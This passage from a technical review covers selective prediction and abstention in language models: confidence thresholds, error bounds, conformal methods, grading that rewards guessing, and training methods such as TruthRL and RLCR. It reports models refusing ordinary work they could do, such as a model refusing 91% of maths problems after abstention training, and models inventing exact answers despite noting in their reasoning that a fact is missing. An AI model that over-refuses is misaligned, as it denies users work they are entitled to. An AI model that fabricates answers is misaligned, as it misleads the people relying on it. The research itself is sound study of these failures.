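Most of the signals catch the missing birth date, but few catch the outdated minister. The change-rate estimate flags the minister but misses the birth date, because it doesn't measure whether the model ever stored the answer. A system that relies on one score will therefore miss one kind of error, and averaging the scores could let several that indicate no problem outweigh the only warning about the minister.

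One alternative is to sort the questions first. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and weighted each predictor by an estimate of the question's ambiguity. Adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every uncertainty score they tried, in some cases by more than 10 points on a measure of how well a score ranks answers for rejection. It helped even on TriviaQA, which was not designed to include ambiguous questions but where about 16% of the questions turned out to be ambiguous. Similar sorting could send questions about office-holders to a change-rate estimate and obscure biographical questions to semantic entropy, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested sorting only for ambiguity and conflicting evidence.

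## Answering only above a confidence threshold

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence score reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains. Unlike training a model to abstain, this does not change the model.

For a question x, let ℓ(x) be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let g(x) be 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

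selective risk = E[ℓ(x) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where E is the average over the questions that users ask. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 700 and gets 35 of those wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 35/700, or 5%. The loss ℓ can also treat some errors as worse than others. For scientific claims, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, assume that endorsing an unsupported claim costs more than rejecting a supported one.

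### From known costs to a limit on errors

The theory began in pattern recognition with papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970, which dealt with the ideal case where the system knows the exact probability p that its answer is right. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for abstaining, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is at least 1 − d. The scoring rule of AA-Omniscience, which rewards answering only when p is above 1/2, corresponds to d = 1/2.

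But language models' probabilities are often wrong, and few organisations can say how many refusals are as bad as one false answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's approach with one that doesn't require weighing refusals against false answers. In the second approach, the operator sets a maximum selective risk and looks for the rule that gives the highest coverage within that limit.

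*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this trade-off without assuming that the probabilities are known. It focuses on the strictest limit, a selective risk of exactly zero, and assumes that some rule in a given family classifies everything correctly. The paper's strategy answers only when all the rules that fit the training examples agree. If the family is finite, the share of cases that the strategy refuses shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. For some infinite families, such as the family of all linear classifiers, a system can sometimes guarantee zero errors only by refusing every case.

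Later work therefore mostly accepts a small error rate. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) searched for a threshold that would keep a trained image classifier's selective risk below a chosen limit with 99.9% probability. One network misclassified about 6.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With a limit of 1%, it classified 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

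### A risk-coverage curve for ten answers

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible threshold. The rows below list ten hypothetical answers in order of confidence. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that answer's confidence.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0% |
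| 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.50 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotted against coverage, the error rate stays at zero up to 40%, jumps to 20%, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and then jumps to 25%. It ends at 30%, the model's error rate when it answers everything. An operator who could tolerate a 15% error rate would set the threshold at 0.70 and answer seven of the ten questions. With a perfect ranking, the three wrong answers would have the lowest scores, and the curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. With random scores, it would stay near 30%.

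Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated score can still produce a good curve. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.70 would be perfectly calibrated, because seven of them are right, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues give a real example from experiments on delegating mathematics problems. One trained model attempted 82.4% of the problems, almost exactly the 81.8% that it could solve. But only 79% of its decisions to attempt or delegate were correct, so it would have done slightly better by attempting every problem.

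Calibration matters for Chow's rule because the rule compares a probability with a penalty. It also affects how answers are ranked by confidence if a model is more overconfident about one type of question than another. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its answers about both celebrities and obscure people, but is right 90% of the time about celebrities and 50% of the time about obscure people. A threshold will treat the two groups alike. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, point out that uneven miscalibration makes selective prediction worse, whereas a uniform bias does not necessarily do so.

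### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The 14% on the invented curve comes from only seven answers, and the next seven could easily include more mistakes. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for such luck by calculating how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Their method uses an uncertainty score, such as semantic entropy, so the system answers when the score is at or below the threshold, and a higher threshold means more answers. It has four steps:

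1. Put a set of held-out questions with known answers to the model, and record each answer's score and whether the answer is right.
2. At each of K thresholds fixed in advance, count the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
4. Choose the highest threshold whose bound is no greater than the target α. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

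With probability at least 1 − δ, the method either returns no threshold or returns one whose true selective risk is at most α. To ensure this, the probability that each bound fails must be at most γ = δ/K. Dividing by K is necessary because trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck.

One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's formula:

bound = errors/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

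The other is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the true error rate at which a sample of n answers would have only a probability γ of containing as few errors as were observed. Geifman and El-Yaniv also used it in 2017.

This invented example uses 1,000 held-out questions, a target of 10%, δ = 5% and ten thresholds, so γ is 0.005. The table shows three of the thresholds.

| Entropy threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
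|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 45 | 7.5% | 14.1% | 10.7% |

At the middle threshold, 0.5, the observed error rate is 5%. Hoeffding's formula adds √(5.30/800), or 8.1 points, giving a bound of 13.1%, which misses the 10% target. The Clopper–Pearson bound is 8.5%, which meets it. At a threshold of 0.9, the observed rate is still below 10%, but neither bound is. If no other threshold above 0.5 meets the target, the method chooses 0.5, and the system will answer about 40% of questions.

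Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open models from 2023 and 2024, using semantic entropy from ten samples per question. They repeated each experiment 100 times, setting the threshold on a random half of the questions and measuring errors on the rest. The table gives results for five models on TriviaQA questions, using Clopper–Pearson bounds.

| Model | Error rate with no threshold | Coverage, 10% target | Selective risk, 10% target | Coverage, 5% target | Runs with no valid threshold, 5% target |
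|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 52% | 8.6% | 24% | 34 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 83% | 9.1% | 39% | 4 of 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 57% | 8.6% | 30% | 99 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 94% | 9.0% | 72% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100% | 8.8% | 62% | 0 of 100 |

At the 10% target, average error rates stayed just below 10%, and the better models lost little coverage. Halving the target to 5% reduced coverage much more. With Hoeffding's formula, six of the seven models had no valid threshold for the 5% target in any of the 100 runs.

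The guarantee is weaker when valid thresholds are rare, because runs without one count as successes. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna-13B had a valid threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 runs, and its average error rate in those runs was 5.5%. If δ were 5%, up to five runs in 100 could return an unsafe threshold, which would be more than a third of those 14. A threshold found in only a few runs may result from a lucky sample.

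The experiments also departed from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm tries every observed score as a threshold and does not divide δ by K. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which needs no such division because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. But their algorithm continues past failures and keeps the highest threshold that passes. This matters for curves like the invented one, where risk rises to 20% and then falls back to 14%. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works on average, but the proof does not strictly apply to them.

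The guarantee also depends on how the developer defines an error. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was high enough. Two sentences that differ only in a date could score as similar, so a guarantee about birth dates would need stricter grading.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods also use held-out questions to set a threshold, but many offer a different guarantee. In split conformal prediction, the system returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90% (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*). For the birth date in the obituary, that set might have to include hundreds of dates.

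Conformal factuality, a method by Mohri and Hashimoto, suits longer answers better. It splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer finds, for each held-out answer, the lowest value at which every remaining claim is true. With 99 held-out answers and a target of 90%, the system uses the 90th lowest of these values. If the lowest such value for a new answer is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the system's threshold has a 90% chance of being high enough to remove all the new answer's false claims.

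This guarantee does not limit selective risk, because an answer with no claims left counts as a success. If the filter empties half of all answers, 20% of the rest could contain false claims and the overall rate would still be 10%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers, and they propose measuring factuality only among non-empty answers.

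Cherian and colleagues instead let the guaranteed probability vary. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, their system had to delete almost the whole answer to give a 90% guarantee, but could keep nearly all of it with a 63% guarantee. The system reports the probability with the answer, so the user can see when the guarantee is weaker.

"Conformal risk control" covers methods that limit other kinds of error, some of them similar to Dong and Shinnou's. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use the term for choosing a threshold with Clopper–Pearson bounds. They tested three small models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% limit on errors and a δ of 5%. Although the held-out and test questions came from the same pool, the error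 rate of one model, Qwen3-4B, exceeded the limit in 11% of trials.

Salem and colleagues blame the small held-out sample of about 586 questions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Clopper–Pearson bounds already allow for sample size. The procedure also tried 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them, and an error rate measured on a few hundred test answers varies by chance.

### When users' questions differ from the held-out ones

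All these guarantees assume that held-out and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when both sets come from a random split of one dataset, but it may fail in real use. For example, a news event can prompt thousands of questions about people who were obscure when the developer set the threshold, or a school may adopt a system that the developer tested on questions from lawyers.

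To test how well confidence scores work when the mix of questions changes, Kamath and colleagues trained a small model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar half. Using its own probabilities to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. A separate classifier raised this to 56% by predicting errors from the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. It was trained on SQuAD and a third dataset that was not in the test. A score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 75%. The researchers used the correct test answers to find these figures, so the figures measure how well each score ranks answers, not whether a threshold set in advance would have achieved 80%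 accuracy.

Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, then applied it to a prompt that told the model to reason step by step. Selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally made little difference. A developer can therefore invalidate a guarantee by editing a prompt, even if users' questions stay the same.

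A threshold set on harder questions can also make a system too cautious on easier ones. When Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder test than ARC, the model answered only 29% of the ARC questions, compared with 70% when they set the threshold on ARC itself.

Developers can correct for some changes, such as covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but the probability of error on each question does not. If questions about obscure people make up 10% of the held-out set but 30% of users' questions, the developer can count each of them three times and give the others less weight. This requires knowing the new mix. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied methods that must guarantee a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate, because a system can meet an error limit by refusing nearly every question. They proved that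 if only the maximum size of the weights is known, no amount of data lets a method certify both limits for every possible shift.

They also ran simulations with 1,024 combinations of settings. Their method certified a threshold in 583 of them with exact weights but in only eight with estimated weights, and it broke neither limit in either case. When they applied it to a shift from SQuAD to NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, it did not certify any threshold.

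Reweighting cannot correct for facts that change, because the same answer to the same question goes from right to wrong. In the earlier example with 400 accepted answers and 20 errors, suppose 100 of the right answers name people in posts that change hands every two years on average. About 39 of those posts will have a new holder after a year, by the change-rate formula of Elbadry and colleagues. The error rate will then be 59/400, or 15%, which is above the 10% target. The model still gives the same answers with the same scores, so the system's coverage stays the same and does not reveal the new errors. The developer can detect them only by regrading the held-out answers against current facts.

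### An average that hides errors on rare facts

Even when the held-out questions match users' questions perfectly, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. Suppose a system accepts 600 answers about common facts, of which 2% are wrong, and 100 about rare facts, of which 23% are wrong. It meets a 5% target, with 12 + 23 = 35 errors in 700 answers, but someone who asks only about rare facts gets a wrong answer nearly a quarter of the time. If the mix changes to 400 common and 300 rare answers, the overall error rate rises to 11%, although the error rate for each type hasn't changed.

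Cherian and colleagues found this pattern in short biographies. After conformal filtering, answers about people probably underrepresented in the training text were substantially less likely to be error-free, even though the guarantee held on average.

Salem and colleagues set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested them on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The table shows how often the overall error rate exceeded 10%.

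| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% |

The overruns were mostly small, since Qwen3-4B's average error rate with one threshold was 9.9%. The researchers also defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined it by a different model's score, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials with a single threshold, compared with 2% to 7% with separate thresholds.

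### The cost of separate thresholds

A developer could set one threshold for common facts and a stricter one for rare facts. An exact guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions, as Cherian and colleagues note, so the practical alternative is a guarantee for each group of questions. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) describes a conformal method for overlapping groups, which would suit questions about facts that are both rare and recent.

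Each group needs its own labelled questions. Even if a model makes no errors on the held-out questions, a Clopper–Pearson bound can meet the target only if there are enough accepted answers. The table shows the minimum number for a δ of 5%, with a single candidate threshold per group. With five groups, each gets a δ of 1%, so that all five guarantees hold together with 95% probability.

| Error target | One group | Each of five groups | Total for five groups |
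|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 220 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 450 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 2,295 |

The number of labelled questions needed rises quickly once some answers are wrong. In the example with 100 rare facts, suppose a stricter threshold keeps 40 answers, one of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2.5%, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is 11%, even with the full δ of 5%. To certify a 5% limit, the developer would need more labelled questions about rare facts, which are the hardest to label because few sources state the answers. Salem and colleagues found the same constraint with Llama on ARC, where the model could answer nothing with 25 labelled questions, 28% of questions with 50, and 70% with 500.

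The paper's own method arranges groups in a hierarchy. It uses the threshold for the most specific group first and falls back to a broader group if the answer doesn't qualify. For Qwen3-4B, it never exceeded the 10% limit on selective risk in 500 trials, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. Selective risk was only 1.8%, so the method refused many questions that it could have answered within the limit. Dividing δ among the groups accounted for about 11 of the 37 percentage points of lost coverage.

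Labeling mistakes can also reduce coverage. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the held-out labels, Qwen3-4B's coverage with a single threshold fell from 85% to 57%. Flipping 10% reduced it to 9%. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips mainly turn right answers into apparent errors and make the threshold stricter. An outdated answer key is more dangerous because it counts some wrong answers as right, which makes the threshold too lenient.

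### When the score does not separate right from wrong

A separate threshold for each type of question helps only if, within that type, the score tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how little a threshold can help otherwise, though it tested product recommendations instead of factual questions. For one model, Mistral, the share of recommended Amazon products that existed in the catalogue fell from 52% for users interested in popular items to 28% for those interested in obscure ones, while its average stated confidence hardly changed. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and target, conformal abstention based on stated confidence lowered the rate of invented products by a median of 0.02 percentage points, and it raised the rate in 18 of them.

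Outdated answers raise the same problem. Semantic entropy barely distinguishes changed facts from unchanged ones, so a stricter entropy threshold would remove correct answers almost as fast as outdated ones. Adjusting the confidence score is unlikely to help. Elbadry and colleagues trained classifiers on models' hidden states to detect correctness, uncertainty and changed facts. When they removed the information that the first two classifiers used and retrained the third, its AUROC moved by at most 0.002, so it evidently relies on different information. It also averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on kinds of facts that were not in its training data. Applying a threshold to that classifier's score, as well as one to confidence, would limit outdated answers better.

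Contested questions often lack agreed labels, so a guarantee of 5% errors can only mean 5% disagreement with whoever labelled the held-out answers. Questions that come with evidence are easier to grade. Abdaljalil and colleagues split a scientific claim into conditions and score each one by how strongly the most supportive sentence supports it, minus how strongly the most opposed sentence contradicts it. A condition scores about zero if it has strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. In their tests on two sets of scientific questions, abstaining when confidence was low substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage.

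The system's overall confidence, however, is the largest absolute difference between the scores for and against any condition essential to the claim. Suppose the evidence supports one condition, with scores of 0.95 for and 0.05 against, but conflicts on another, with 0.9 each way. The overall confidence is 0.90, so the system may well answer despite the conflict. If it does, and 0.9 is enough to count as a contradiction, it will reject the claim, even though its confidence comes entirely from the condition the evidence supports. The smallest difference is 0, so using that instead would make the system abstain.

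## Rewarding and training models to abstain

Developers can train a model to decline questions instead of relying on a confidence threshold, but the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. On most tests, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is 1 in 365.

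One example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, a later model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. Their net scores, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, would be −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so the older model's lead had come from guessing more often.

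Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential tests from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 that a fair answer containing invented facts could score.

The argument shows which behaviour the scores reward, but not how strongly they influence developers. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on this test. Some benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, already deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot offset the many that reward guessing, so the main tests need to change.

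### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still scores 0. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold t. The table gives t for several penalties, along with the average score for an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score at 70% confidence |
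|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. Answering then earns p points on average and abstaining earns t, so a model should again answer only when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They therefore propose an open rubric, where the scoring rule is stated in the question. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when the penalty is large.

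### What happened when the question stated the penalty

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four models in February 2026, with and without a consistency check. In the check, a model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the score without the check, then with it. Where the rule was included in the question, it was written as the equivalent credit for abstaining.

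| Model | Accuracy, ordinary grading | Score, unstated penalty of 1 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, which counts right answers but gives no credit for avoiding wrong ones. Subtracting Gemini's unstated-penalty score from its accuracy shows that the check removed 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 10 right ones.

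The middle column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped, because the models adjusted to it. Even without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

However, the models did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A score below zero means that a model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the stated threshold, so at a threshold of 90%, each model got fewer than 90% of its answers right.

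Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, which makes tests with unstated rules more realistic. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". The researchers used each model's default settings, so the table does not rank the four models fairly. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one. The experiment cannot show whether developers would adopt the check if leaderboards changed.

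### Training on examples of refusal

The most direct way to teach abstention is to show a model questions it can't answer, paired with "I don't know". One such method is R-Tuning. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version of it for comparison with their own method. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times.
2. If none of the 256 answers is right, replace the reference answer with "I don't know".
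3. Train the model to reproduce the reference answers, including the replaced ones.

Without the second step, this kind of training can make a model give more wrong answers, because learning to reproduce answers it has not stored also teaches it to answer when it lacks the information. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers alone, its share of wrong answers on CRAG, a set of factual questions, rose from 44.5% to 71.1%.

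R-Tuning reduced wrong answers to 39.5%, but right answers also fell, from 40.1% to 25.8%. The model also began refusing questions it could answer. Before training, it solved 83% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it solved 2% and refused 91%. The training labels record what the model could answer before training, so they become less accurate as training changes the model.

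### Scoring abstention between right and wrong

Reinforcement learning scores the responses that the model currently produces, instead of training it on fixed labels. TruthRL gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

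The table applies this to invented groups of four responses, one of which is "I don't know". It shows that response's reward minus the group's average, first with abstaining scored −1, the same as an error, and then with it scored 0. GRPO also divides this difference by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change its sign.

| Other three responses | Abstaining scores −1 | Abstaining scores 0 |
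|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong | 0 | +0.75 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 3 right | −1.50 | −0.75 |

If abstaining scores −1, training never favours it, even when every attempted answer is wrong. If it scores 0, training favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. This matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, answering without retrieval:

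| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Correct answers only | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scores −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining scores 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

*Calculated from the other two columns.*

TruthRL removed nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. With retrieval, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The trained model abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method answered correctly, but on only 2.7% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

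These gains come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the training can fail badly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 1 for solving a mathematics problem, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The model ended up abstaining on every training problem. Early in training, such a model solves few problems, so abstaining brings a higher average reward on almost all of them. Once it always abstains, every response gets the same reward, so training no longer pushes it to attempt an answer. In a maze task with a small network, any reward of 0.3 or more for giving up made the network always give up, while a reward of 0.1 made it stop giving up. Other methods, such as *TIAR* (2026), adjust the weight given to abstention during training.

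Arora and colleagues instead changed the quantity that training maximises. Where c is the value of abstaining, their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so training strongly pushes a model that always abstains to try answering again. If the model gets a question right with probability p when it tries, the best policy is to answer every time when p is at least c, and to answer a share (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time when p is below c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.2, that share is a quarter, whereas the simple reward would favour never answering. The model therefore keeps attempting problems that it might learn to solve.

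The team trained one model at five values of c, each with its own instruction, ranging from always attempting an answer to being careful and not guessing. On AIME, a mathematics competition, switching a model with 4 billion parameters from the most optimistic instruction to the most cautious lowered its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its accuracy by only 3.1 points. The instruction works much like the stated penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, except that the model has been trained to respond to it.

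### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model can also learn to give each answer an honest confidence score and leave the decision to a threshold outside it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method for this called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

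If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, and that highest value is p². For example, an answer with p = 0.7 earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This second property depends on the penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also common in forecasting, an honest answer with p = 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would score higher by giving a useless answer than an uncertain one.

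Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Measure | Ordinary, HotpotQA | RLCR, HotpotQA | Ordinary, other datasets | RLCR, other datasets |
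|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training left the model's stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it moderately useful with almost no loss of accuracy. But on the six datasets the model wasn't trained on, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

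In Arora and colleagues' tests on mathematics, GracefulRL solved more problems at a given error rate than RLCR with a threshold. But RLCR is more flexible in practice, because an operator can choose any threshold after training, while the GracefulRL model learned only five levels of caution.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

TruthRL and RLCR both add to a reward that would otherwise count only right answers. Many reasoning models owe much of their skill to training with that simpler reward. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how such training affects abstention, using 20 datasets that together contain over 35,000 questions a model should not answer outright. The questions fall into six groups: those with no known answer, those with a false premise, those whose answer may have changed, those that are subjective, those that leave out necessary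 facts, and those whose meaning is unclear.

For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Abstaining here includes saying "I don't know", pointing out what is missing, expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. A language model classifies each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

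Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where reasoning had made one of the models, s1.1, more accurate. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers.

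In tests of successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, training on example conversations and on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary facts. Abstention then fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks with checkable answers. The grading argument predicts this drop when the reward gives nothing for abstaining. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but an instruction listing when to abstain helped.

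The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, but newer tests found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions on questions that lacked necessary information. The reasoning models again did worse at abstaining, and they wrote long chains of reasoning when they should have stopped. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, more reasoning effort reduced abstention across OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. Six models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects. This test is weaker evidence about chatbots because instructions for robots are very different from factual questions.

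The problem seems to be more that models answer despite detecting missing information than that they fail to detect it. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call that leaves out the rate for the first 16 minutes. Qwen3 models often state in their reasoning that the rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly noted a missing fact, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

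Li and Gu corrected much of this by training on the payphone question alone, without an answer key. They made a frozen copy of the model and gave it an extra instruction to abstain if the question lacked the information needed. In each of ten rounds, the original model wrote 32 responses without that instruction, and training then moved the original's probability for every token closer to the copy's.

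| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Given the extra instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The gain extended to history and graduate-level science, but the result depended on the training example. Overall accuracy was 66.9% without training, 86.6% after training on the payphone question, and between 66.7% and 83.9% after training on six other unanswerable questions. Li and Gu's method for choosing an example ranked the payphone question 541st of 599, so a developer who followed the ranking would not have picked it.

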